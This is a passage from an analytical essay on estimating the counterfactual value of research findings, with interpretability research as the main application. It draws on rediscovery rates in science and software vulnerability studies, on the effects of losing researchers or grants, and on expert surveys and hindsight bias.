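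Some Soviet results seem to have remained useful and unfamiliar to Americans for years. After 1990, the share of American citations that went to old Soviet papers rose 40% above its earlier trend. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the influx of Soviet mathematicians greatly increased the total output of mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them. He proposes testing this by counting how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart.

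Sometimes people rediscover a published result because they haven't read about it. Borjas and Doran recount that NASA announced in January 1962 that a satellite had detected a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity went largely unnoticed for much longer. He worked them out by crossing pea plants and published them in 1866. In 1900, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results within months of one another. Historians dispute how much each had worked out before reading Mendel, and whether Tschermak understood the laws.

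A single wait of 34 years would suggest a rate of about 3% a year, close to Clancy's figure for ordinary papers. But at a constant 3%, the chance that two more independent discoverers would follow the first within a year is less than one in two thousand. The rate had almost certainly risen by 1900, when biologists knew much more about cells and chromosomes than Mendel had. Mendel's case is also a poor guide to the typical wait, because papers that nobody ever rediscovered or reread don't become famous examples.

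### Software flaws that someone keeps secret

The best measurements of rediscovery time come from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider misuse it, for example by running their own code on someone else's computer. Some companies and governments look for vulnerabilities and keep them secret to break into systems or test defenses. Because the flaws are secret, other people keep looking for them, and the holder can record when someone else announces the same flaw.

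For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records from one such group, which they call BUSBY. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and it "dies" when someone outside the group finds and discloses a vulnerability it depends on. Using an exploit could reveal the vulnerability, but none of the vulnerability researchers Ablon and Bogart spoke to believed this had happened with their exploits.

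Outsiders had found about 40% of the flaws by the end of the period. We can't calculate the average rediscovery time from those alone, because the flaws that were still secret are censored cases, meaning we know only that their rediscovery times exceed the observation period.

### Censored cases and survival analysis

An invented example shows how to handle findings that nobody has rediscovered yet. Suppose that researchers withhold eight findings. Others rediscover four of them after 1, 2, 4 and 8 years. Nobody has rediscovered the other four by the time observation ends, after 3, 5, 6 and 10 years.

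Averaging only the four known rediscovery times gives 3.75 years, or a rate of 27% a year. This is much too high, because it ignores the 24 years during which the other findings went without rediscovery. If the rate is constant, the standard estimate divides the number of rediscoveries by all the years of observation:

h = 4 / (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 3 + 5 + 6 + 10) = 4/39 ≈ 10% a year

The average wait is then almost ten years. At a 5% discount rate, the counterfactual share is 33%, compared with 16% if we drop the censored cases.

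The Kaplan–Meier method avoids assuming a constant rate. Each time someone rediscovers a finding, we look at how many findings were still under observation and not yet rediscovered, and calculate the fraction that survived that moment. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated chance that a finding remains without rediscovery:

| Year | Findings still at risk | Rediscovered | Fraction surviving | Estimated chance of no rediscovery so far |
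|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 30% |

The finding we stopped observing after three years counts in the first two rows and then drops out. By year eight only two findings are left, so one rediscovery halves the estimate. With only four rediscoveries in 39 years of observation, a 95% confidence interval for the constant rate runs from about 3% to 26%, and the counterfactual share could be anywhere from 16% to 64%.

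Both methods assume that the time when observation ends is unrelated to how close a rediscovery was. This is reasonable when a study ends on a fixed date, but it would be wrong if, for example, the researchers published a finding as soon as they heard a rival was working on it.

Ablon and Bogart applied the Kaplan–Meier method to 127 exploits with suitable records. Outsiders had found a quarter of them after 1.5 years, half after 5.1 years and three quarters after 9.5 years. These figures correspond to discovery rates of roughly 19%, 11% and 16% a year in the three successive periods, with no clear trend. Ablon and Bogart therefore also fitted a model with a constant rate, which gave an average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). This gives some support to Clancy's assumption, though finding a flaw in existing software is a much narrower task than most research.

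They also checked whether the type of flaw, the affected platform or the availability of source code predicted how long an exploit would last. None had a statistically significant effect, perhaps because the sample was small.

### Why two studies of software flaws disagree

Ablon and Bogart also calculated how much of a stockpile outsiders would find in a given period if the holder regularly removed flaws that had become public. The median was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over ninety days.

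Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got much higher figures. They examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, that had been reported to the makers of four programs. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, where the records were poor. These are corrected figures. The first version of the study gave higher rates for both browsers, partly because it counted some Chrome duplicates that Google's testing software had filed automatically.

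Herr and colleagues could observe duplicates only until the software maker released a fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. OpenSSL's records missed even Heartbleed, which two groups found within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. These gaps should make the estimates too low, yet 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had a second report within three months.

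The two studies define rediscovery differently. Herr and colleagues count any case where two independent parties find the same flaw, even if one of them is the software maker's own security team or its automated tests. Ablon and Bogart count only finds by outsiders who made the flaw public, so their data would miss any group that found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret.

The flaws differ as well. BUSBY wanted flaws it could turn into working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups may look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different techniques. People who run similar automated tools on the same browser are much more likely to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues also start counting when someone first reports a flaw, and more than 60% of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month. A stockpile also contains flaws that have already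 survived for years, which may be harder to find than average.

Some of the disagreement comes from how Ablon and Bogart summarize their data. If outsiders find flaws at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies that they find about 13% in a year, more than twice the 5.76% reported for a stockpile. The stockpile figure is a median over many yearly periods, and it includes flaws that disappeared when programmers revised the code and some whose status was unknown. The survival analysis that produced the 6.9-year average leaves those out, along with flaws in products that no longer receive updates. Many of the omitted flaws had gone undiscovered for some time, so leaving them out makes lifetimes look shorter. It would have been better to treat them as censored. The yearly rate for BUSBY's flaws is probably between 6% and 13%.

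Rediscovery rates may be much higher now, because many people use AI to search for flaws. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, have more than one report, while Greg KH (2026) describes duplicate reports of Linux flaws arriving within days.

### Interpretability's rediscovery rate

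For interpretability, we have to start from these rates and adjust for the field's circumstances. The rate may be lower because few groups do this research. But researchers who read the same papers tend to work on similar topics, as the two wartime camps did before they lost contact, so a few groups that follow each other closely could duplicate more work than a larger number of isolated ones.

Fast publication probably raises the true rate of rediscovery, because other researchers quickly get the results they need for the next step. But it also makes the rate hard to measure, since a finding may stay unpublished for only a few months. Researchers who suspect that a rival is close to the same finding will hurry to publish, which ends observation just when a rediscovery was likely. Standard survival methods would then underestimate the rate.

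Lack of access to models can delay rediscovery, much as Borjas and Doran think limited funding for equipment held back Soviet work in computer science. If a finding depends on a company's private model, outsiders may have almost no chance of rediscovering it until they get a comparable model. Suppose this takes two years, nobody else inside the company makes the discovery in the meantime, and h is 10% from then on. With a discount rate of 5%, the delay raises the counterfactual share from 33% to 40%. The effect can be larger for a finding that people need by a certain date. If the deadline is three years away, the delay raises the share from 74% to 90%.

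The largest adjustment may depend on whether anyone could have foreseen that the finding would matter. Many researchers already want a reliable way to tell from a model's internals that it is lying, so Clancy's 10% a year seems a better starting point for that finding than 2–3%. If a researcher notices an odd pattern while studying something else, and its importance becomes clear only years later, the lower rate is more plausible.

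Like counts of multiples, these rates are a poor guide to a world without interpretability. The relevant delay in that world is how long behavioral researchers would take to reach a different finding that supports the same practical decision.

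## What happens when researchers or funding are removed

Rediscovery rates describe single findings, but funders and employers usually decide which people or teams to support. Removing a researcher affects many findings, including some by colleagues who relied on that researcher's ideas. It may also make room for someone else. Replaceability is the extent to which others would have done the work if the researcher, team or field had been absent.

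### The replaceability argument

*'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), by 80,000 Hours, an organization that helps people choose careers that do good, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon hadn't taken the job, someone else probably would have, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives saved.

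80,000 Hours still accepts the argument that a person's impact is smaller than it looks because someone else could have filled the job, but it apologizes for having sometimes presented this too simply, which may have put people off valuable jobs. The argument doesn't show how much smaller the impact is, and half of a large impact is still large. An employer that loses its first choice may hire nobody at that salary, or may have to hire someone much worse. If the first choice takes the job, the runner-up is free to do something useful elsewhere.

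A replacement usually leaves another post empty, which can greatly change the estimate of how much a researcher adds. Suppose that Ana would produce 10 units of value a year in a research post and that Ben, the runner-up, would produce 9. The difference in that post is only 1 unit, but if Ana declines, Ben leaves a post where he was producing 8. Carla then produces 7 in Ben's old post, and the post where she was producing 6 stays empty. The three posts together yield 24 units if Ana accepts and 16 if she declines, so she adds 8.

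If a newcomer to the profession then fills Carla's old post and produces 5, Ana adds only 3, plus whatever the newcomer would have produced in another line of work. In either case, we also have to subtract what Ana would otherwise have produced. Her replaceability therefore depends on where the chain of replacements ends, which is very hard to learn by interviewing one employer.

### Collaborators after a leading scientist's death

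Productive scientists may choose to work with each other, so we can't measure replaceability by checking whether they have productive colleagues. *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* (Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, 2025) describes the same problem with universities and innovative firms. Both might do well in Silicon Valley partly because the pleasant weather attracts talented people, even if the universities' research did nothing for the firms. Economists therefore look for events that remove researchers for reasons unrelated to how the research was going.

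In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied how the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active in research affected their coauthors' output. They identified 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools and matched nearly all of them to coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. The matched pairs had similar career ages, publication records and histories of collaboration. They then compared how each group's output changed, weighting every paper by how often researchers cite its journal.

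After a star scientist died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%. The average star had 47 such coauthors, so a 5% loss for each adds up to the output of about two and a half average coauthors, or somewhat less if they wrote some of the missing papers together.

The loss took three or four years to become statistically significant, and the coauthors never recovered. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it takes time to use up a star's last ideas, and that coauthors may not feel the absence until they next apply for a grant. They also doubt that the coauthors mainly lacked the star's labor, because the loss was permanent and those who had worked with the star most often or most recently didn't fare significantly worse than the others. Coauthors of stars with ties to government funding panels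 fared no worse than the rest. The loss was larger for coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's, and the regression coefficients imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter with the most overlap and 6% for the others.

The decline suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas, although a star's influence over journal editors could also explain some of it. The decline doesn't measure how much science as a whole lost, because the comparison covers only people who had published with the star, and somebody else may have taken up the work those coauthors didn't do.

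### Newcomers to the field

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They defined 3,076 narrow subfields around the scientists' recent work by grouping papers on similar subjects. For comparison, they built subfields around papers by eminent living scientists of similar age. These papers came from the same journals and years as those of the scientists who died, and had similar numbers of authors and citations.

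After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more, both relative to the comparison subfields. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline lowered total output by about 2.3%, while everyone else's increase raised it by about 7.7%. The net gain of 5.4% is close to the 5.2% that Azoulay and colleagues estimated directly, though their estimate is imprecise. A star's death could therefore do lasting damage to a research group without reducing the subfield's total output.

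These counts leave out the star's own papers. If the star had been writing more than about 5% of the papers in a subfield, and would have kept doing so, a gain of 5.2% among everyone else wouldn't fully make up for the loss. The new papers may also differ in value from the ones the star would have written. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers, and the least cited papers showed none. The new papers addressed the subfield's main questions, but drew on more recent research and seldom cited the star.

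Outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield wrote most of the new papers. They had apparently been reluctant to compete with a leading figure, since the increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on funding panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or held influential positions, but these differences were mostly not statistically significant.

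But the outsiders' total output didn't rise. Their new papers replaced papers they would have written in other subfields, as when Ben leaves one post to fill another. A study of the star's subfield alone wouldn't have shown the loss to those other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues therefore decline to say whether science overall gained or lost. A leading figure may deter useful newcomers but could also provide shared methods that a young field needs.

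They also warn against applying the results to other kinds of research. When frontier work requires expensive equipment, they expect insiders to take over, because outsiders can't easily get access to it. Research on the largest AI models may be closer to that case than to work in small life-science laboratories.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many members and others lost none, so economists can compare the scientists who stayed in each. The economist Fabian Waldinger did this for physicists, chemists and mathematicians in *Peer effects in science* (2011), using records of every scientist in those subjects at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no effect on the productivity of those who stayed, even when they lost very distinguished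 local colleagues.

This seems to conflict with the damage to coauthors after a star's death, but colleagues in the same department often work on different problems, and the coauthors of dead stars did no worse at the star's institution than elsewhere. An early draft of *Peer Effects in Science* reported that professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, but not on the quality of their department. It also found that faculty quality mattered a great deal for doctoral students. A study of established researchers would miss the harm to students from losing good faculty, since the effects of worse training might take years to appear.

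The dismissals harmed departments more than they harmed the publication records of the scientists who stayed. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings but left many of the scientists. Losing 10% of scientific staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of physical facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. The two results on staff are compatible because a department loses the work of the people who leave, even if those who stay keep publishing as before. It may then fail to attract equally good replacements.

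Many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad, so the world did not lose everything their departments lost. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, found that American inventors' patenting rose by 31% in the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Émigrés might have gone into fields that were already growing in America, so Moser and colleagues also used the earlier specialties of all the dismissed chemists to predict where the émigrés would have an effect, and again found a substantial increase. The émigrés helped mainly by drawing new people into their fields.

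We can't subtract the American gain from the German loss, because one study counts patents and the other scientific output. The émigrés' new recruits may also have given up other work. Even so, measuring replaceability only at the departments that dismissed people would have greatly overstated the loss to science. The persecution also disrupted whole universities, so we can't easily apply these numbers to a laboratory that loses one team.

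### Grants won and lost by a narrow margin

Removing a grant is a milder test than removing a researcher, because the researcher stays in place. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applications to the NIH between 1980 and 2000. As *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* explains, they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. These applicants should be nearly equal in ability and project quality, so any later difference in output probably comes from the grant.

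Jacob and Lefgren found that winning a standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that applicants who narrowly missed a grant found money elsewhere. But that money might otherwise have gone to other researchers. In that case, the loss passes down a chain of funders, as it does down a chain of job candidates, and a study of the original applicants can't show where it ends.

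The result also covers only applications near the cutoff. The strongest projects might have depended more on their grants, or might have found other support even more easily. The result doesn't show what would happen if a funder cut its whole budget, either. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* separates the effect of giving money to one researcher over another from the effect of the total amount of funding. If a field loses most of its funding at once, its researchers can't all replace their grants from the same few remaining sources.

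### Removing people from interpretability

No published study appears to have applied any of these designs to interpretability. Basic data on its workforce are also scarce. *ai safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time researchers were working on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. This includes many people who work on other approaches to safety, and it doesn't establish how many work on interpretability or what fraction of those belong to the largest few teams. The estimate also probably misses some organizations, since the analyst told a commenter that he hadn't known about several of the ones the commenter listed.

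That fraction matters for estimating what one laboratory's team adds. In the basic model's invented example, behavioral researchers would reach the finding at a rate of 2.5% a year, other interpretability researchers at 6.5%, and its own author, after dropping it once, at 1%. If the author's colleagues at the same laboratory account for 4 of those 6.5 percentage points, removing the whole team leaves a rediscovery rate of 5%. With a discount rate of 5%, the finding's counterfactual share is then 50%. If the colleagues account for only 1 point, the remaining rate is 8% and the share is 38%. Removing the author alone gives a share of 36% in both cases. Counting researchers is therefore not enough to estimate how replaceable a team is. We also need to know who could have made the same finding and whether they had access to a suitable model.

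In principle, growth makes it easier to replace people. From 2022 to 2025, technical AI safety added the equivalent of about 100 researchers a year, so hiring at that pace would replace a team of 30 in less than four months. But new researchers may lack the team's experience, and the hiring would have happened anyway. When life scientists died, their coauthors had many potential new collaborators and still didn't recover. The newcomers' gains also built up over several years, which could be too slow for a finding needed before the next few models come out.

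The effect depends just as much on what the removed researchers would do next. Interpretability researchers know how to run experiments on language models, so many could probably do behavioral research. If the laboratory's team in the example above switched to behavioral research and raised the behavioral rate from 2.5% to 4%, the remaining rediscovery rate would be 6.5% and the counterfactual share would fall from 50% to 43%. The émigré chemists are an encouraging precedent, but they mostly continued in their own specialties, whereas someone who switches from studying a model's internals to studying its behavior gives up some expertise.

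Researchers could also move from behavioral research into interpretability. If a leading interpretability researcher left and outsiders came in, as they did in the life sciences after leading scientists died, some of them might be behavioral researchers. Interpretability would then look easy to replace, even though behavioral research had lost some of its researchers. If the entire field were removed, nobody could move into it, so the results on individual deaths are a poor guide to what would happen.

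A team's change of direction is a weaker natural experiment than a researcher's sudden death, because the team may drop a line of research when it expects little further progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had stopped hoping that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models and had come to see it as one useful tool among many, according to a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. If a team dropped a line of research after such a change of mind, we could measure how much the work slowed down, but the slowdown might reflect the state of the research as well as the team's absence.

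A better study would need departures that had nothing to do with the promise of the work, such as those caused by illness, visa problems or a funder's unrelated bankruptcy. One possible case is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which ended a philanthropic fund that had supported AI safety research. The study would also need dated records of who worked on what, including unpublished work inside companies, and similar research topics that lost nobody for comparison. It would have to include the next jobs of the people who left and the work that any newcomers gave up. To compare interpretability with behavioral research, it would need a record of which practical conclusions each field reached and when.

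Even then, the sample might be too small. The estimate of the coauthors' loss from 112 sudden deaths in the life sciences had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If ten departures from interpretability were each as informative as one of those deaths, the margin would be about 16 points, and a loss of 8% would be indistinguishable from no loss.

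## Expert judgments of what would have happened otherwise

Too few researchers have left interpretability for us to learn much from their departures, but we can ask informed people what would have happened without a finding. Doing this in a structured way is called counterfactual elicitation. Experts know things that no database contains, such as which projects a laboratory abandoned and which rival was a month away from the same result. They can also judge whether a different finding would have served the same purpose, which can't be determined by counting duplicate discoveries. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the finding, so experts who are wrong may never find out.

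### Innovations that depended on academic research

The best-known survey of this kind is Mansfield (1991), *Academic research and industrial innovation*, which concerns the value of university research to industry. Mansfield asked top research executives at a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. He asked what share would have been delayed by a year or more, or never developed, without academic research from the fifteen years before the innovation reached the market.

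The answers averaged 11% for new products and 9% for new processes. Drug companies gave 27% and 29%, while oil companies gave 1% for both. Executives said their firms could have developed another 8% of products and 6% of processes without academic research, but at much greater cost and over a longer time. Mansfield notes that trying to do so often seemed uneconomic. Some of these innovations would therefore have been delayed too, and the 11% depends partly on whether executives considered what their firm could have done or what it would have done.

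The firms estimated that the innovations that depended on academic research would otherwise have been delayed by an average of at least nine years. Mansfield explains that companies often had little reason to do the research themselves, because they couldn't use it directly or couldn't keep the profits from it. If the other 89% of new products would have arrived on time, the average delay across all of them would have been only about one year.

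We can convert a delay into a counterfactual share. If someone else would have made a discovery exactly T years later, the original discovery adds only the benefits of those T years, and its share of the gross value is

1 − e^(−rT)

At a discount rate of 5%, a nine-year delay gives a share of 36%. If half the delays were one year and the other half seventeen, the average delay would still be nine years, but the average share would be 31%, because discounting makes later years count for less. Asking experts for the probabilities of several delays is therefore better than asking for a single average.

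For his comparison, Mansfield imagined all academic research ending permanently while research elsewhere continued at the same level. The people and money would leave academia, and he did not allow them "to do the same or similar work elsewhere". This matches the world in which interpretability and its resources both disappear. If the academics had moved to company laboratories instead, they might have made some of the same findings there, and the delays would have been shorter. The executives may have imagined a different world, since the survey question, as Mansfield reports it, mentions only the absence of academic research.

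His most quoted result is a 28% annual return to society on academic research. He assumed that benefits begin seven years after the research and last eight years, slightly less than the delay the firms had estimated. If C is one year's spending and X the yearly benefit, the return is the interest rate i that solves

C = X·[1/(1+i)^7 + 1/(1+i)^8 + … + 1/(1+i)^14]

A return of 28% implies that X is about 1.4 times C. With that ratio fixed, the return falls to about 20% if the delay is three years instead of eight, and rises to only 30% if nobody else would ever have made the findings. Mansfield could therefore say that his result didn't depend much on the executives' guesses about delay. For the same reason, we can't infer much about the length of the delay from a high return. The return falls sharply only for very short delays, to about 5% for a delay of one year.

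### The budget office's criticisms and a German survey

The Bush administration cited Mansfield's estimate in two budgets to argue for more spending on basic research. A House committee then asked the Congressional Budget Office to review it. Webre (1993), in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, found the methods generally sensible and thought the true return was probably high, but doubted that anyone could know it with much precision.

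Webre objected to using the figure in budgets mainly because it describes the average return on all academic research, as Mansfield himself had said. A government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar. The scientists whose work industry used most already received a large share of the funding, so a small increase or cut would mostly affect unknown researchers at the start of their careers. Similarly, asking experts about a world without interpretability wouldn't tell a funder what one more interpretability team would add.

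Mansfield's omissions include the value of the students whom academic researchers train, which makes the return look too low, and the cost of national laboratories whose equipment academics use, which makes it look too high. He calculated that if he had underestimated costs by 25%, the return would be 25% instead of 28%.

Webre also considered the question about delay very subjective, because it is hard to predict how long research will take. He thought that slightly different wording might have produced results much closer to those of earlier surveys. One earlier study had found that about 7% of innovations came from inventions conceived at universities. Mansfield's definition was broader, because it included research that was necessary for a product but didn't supply the invention itself. Webre thought Mansfield's definition was probably closer to how the economy works.

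*Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany* (Beise and Stahl, 1998) used almost the same question a few years later. Beise and Stahl surveyed roughly 2,300 manufacturing firms by post, asking whether they had recently introduced any innovation that, without recent public research, they would have developed at least a year later or not at all. Just under 9% of the innovating firms said yes. In industries that spend heavily on research, 16% did.

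Beise and Stahl counted firms, whereas Mansfield counted products, so the similarity between this figure and Mansfield's 11% is misleading. If 5% of products depended on public research and every firm introduced two products, nearly 10% of firms would have at least one dependent product. Sales allow a better comparison, and dependent products brought in less than 5% of German firms' sales of new products. The German survey also covered much smaller firms and included public laboratories as well as universities, so it isn't a direct replication of Mansfield's.

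Beise and Stahl interviewed about a dozen heads of research and concluded that the interviewees understood the question, but they may not have known the answer. A company that copies a rival's product may have no idea that the original depended on public research. Among the firms that reported an innovation that depended on public research, a fifth didn't say which type of institution had helped, either because they didn't know or because they wanted to keep it private. An engineer who improves a language model could likewise use an idea from interpretability without knowing where it came from.

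### Assuming a five-year delay

Evaluators can assume the same delay for every case instead of asking for a separate estimate for each. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) did this in reviewing more than two decades of research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels at the US Department of Energy. In most of the review's 39 case studies, companies or other agencies had also contributed, and the review committee found no reliable way to quantify the department's share. The committee instead tried to describe what would not have happened if the department had done nothing.

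The National Research Council committee still needed numbers for its cost-benefit estimates. It assumed that each technology would have reached the market five years later without the government, as its methods chapter, *Framework for the Study*, explains. If a technology arrived in 1992, the committee compared its actual sales with a scenario in which the same pattern of sales began in 1997. The committee wanted a cautious rule it could apply to every case, and it warned readers not to take five years as the true effect.

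The three technologies with the largest measured savings show how much the rule matters. Low-emission glass reduces heat loss through windows, electronic ballasts control the current in fluorescent lamps, and more efficient compressors reduce the electricity that refrigerators use. The case studies in *Energy Research at DOE* give the savings before and after the committee applied the rule, without discounting:

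| Technology | All savings | Savings credited after the five-year rule | Share credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-emission glass | $37 billion | $7.7 billion | 21% |
| Electronic ballasts | $32 billion | $15 billion | 47% |
| Refrigerator compressors | $9 billion | $7 billion | 78% |

The same five-year delay therefore produces very different shares of credit. Sales of low-emission glass had leveled off at about 35% of the window market by 1993, so sales in the imagined history caught up after about 1997, and the department received almost no credit from then on. For compressors, the committee counted only refrigerators sold by 1990. Better compressors appeared in 1986 in the imagined history, so their sales had little time to catch up. The share credited depends on the length of the delay, how quickly people adopt the technology, and when the evaluator stops counting.

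The committee's own evidence often suggested a longer delay. Major window manufacturers had shown no interest in low-emission glass until others had proved that it worked. The National Research Council calculated that assuming a ten-year delay would have raised the credited savings from $7.7 billion to $20 billion. A note on compressors estimates that the improved models would have started to spread about ten years later without the program. In that case, the department should get credit for the full $9 billion. The large ballast makers had all considered and rejected electronic ballasts, and one bought the technology from a small firm and tried to keep it off the market. The committee thought that companies might never have made electronic ballasts without the program.

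A fixed rule makes projects easier to compare and prevents evaluators from choosing a flattering delay for each one, but it discards what they have learned about individual cases. This didn't matter much for the committee's main conclusion, because even a much shorter delay would have justified the spending. The three technologies account for nearly all of the roughly $30 billion in net savings that the National Research Council credited to the efficiency projects it could measure, and the department had spent only about $12 million on them.

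Nobody has comparable dollar figures for interpretability, so the choice of delay could decide the result. With a constant yearly benefit and a 5% discount rate, the counterfactual share is 5% for a one-year delay, 22% for five years and 39% for ten. An evaluator who uses a standard delay should show the result for several delays.

Congress later asked for a way to estimate the benefits of energy research in advance. The National Research Council's *Methodology for Estimating Prospective Benefits of Energy Efficiency and Fossil Energy R&D* (2004), a letter describing the new committee's plans, said that the value of funding a project depends on whether a private company would have done equivalent work. The committee planned to have panels of outside experts estimate the chances of technical and commercial success. Because the panels would make their estimates in advance, they couldn't be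 influenced by knowing the result.

### Why known findings look obvious

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know how something turned out, to overestimate how predictable it was. Fischhoff (1975) gave people short accounts of historical events or clinical cases, each with four possible outcomes. One account, which LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes, concerned an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. The possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

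Some participants read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one, although in three of the four groups it was false. Those who had read an outcome judged it more likely than those who hadn't, whether or not it was true. The outcome they read also affected which facts in the account they considered relevant. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated how likely they would have thought it.

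Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But other researchers have found hindsight bias in many settings, so ignoring it would be unwise.

The bias also affects judgments about research. *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) begins with observers who say that a study's results were so predictable that nobody needed to conduct it. Participants read descriptions of experiments, including one in which researchers would inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, then see whether it behaved like a mother. Participants who had read the first result were more confident that further trials would repeat it than participants who had only imagined getting that result.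 FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

A behavioral researcher who reads an interpretability paper might sincerely believe that behavioral tests would soon have led to the same conclusion. Suppose a company needs a finding within two years. Before the finding appeared, the researcher would have given behavioral methods a 30% chance of producing it in time. After reading the paper, the researcher says 50%. The estimated counterfactual share falls from 70% to 50%, although nothing has changed about what would have happened without interpretability.

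The error can also go the other way. An interpretability researcher who knows that a finding came from studying a model's internals may find it hard to imagine another way of discovering it. We can't assume these errors cancel out, even if a survey includes equal numbers of both groups.

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the bias, but did not eliminate it, by asking participants to explain how the opposite result could have come about. An interviewer can similarly ask experts how others might have reached a finding, and what might have stopped them, before asking for any probabilities.

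### Forecasts that someone can check

The surest way to avoid hindsight bias is to collect predictions before anyone knows the result. Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in *Predict science to improve science* (2019) that social scientists should do this routinely. A record of what experts expected shows how much a study changed their minds, and makes it harder for them to claim afterward that they already knew the result. It can also make a study that finds no effect more interesting, if most experts had expected an effect.

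An interpretability team could do the same before it publishes, for example by asking behavioral researchers how likely it is that a certain model recognizes when someone is testing it. If the team finds that it does, the finding adds little to what the researchers already believed if they said 90%, and much more if they said 10%.

However, surprise is an imperfect measure of counterfactual value. Behavioral researchers might give a conclusion only a 10% chance of being true and still be about to run the experiment that would establish it. They might also be almost certain of a conclusion but never test it, and a cautious company might then not act on it. The team should therefore also ask whether anyone plans to test the conclusion by other means, and how soon they expect an answer.

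Predictions about real events can't show whether someone is good at judging what would have happened in a different history. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, approached this problem with its FOCUS program (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Forecasters studied one history of a simulated world and estimated what would have happened if some event had gone differently. The organizers could then rerun the simulation with that change and score the estimates.

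If the simulation includes chance events, one rerun isn't enough to judge a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability that a country would have avoided war. The organizers run the altered history 1,000 times, and the country avoids war in 650 of the runs. The forecaster was off by only five percentage points, but a single rerun could easily have ended in war and made the estimate look poor.

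Nobody knows how well this skill transfers to questions about research. A simulation follows fixed rules, whereas what would have happened without a scientific finding depends on people's interests, funding and luck. Software flaws that were kept secret offer a more realistic test, because their holders recorded when outsiders found them. Forecasters could read a description of a flaw and estimate the chance that someone else would find it within a year.

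### Judgments about alignment research

Nobody appears to have published a structured survey of what would have happened without a particular interpretability finding. We instead have arguments by individuals, such as those of Segerie and Potts about induction heads.

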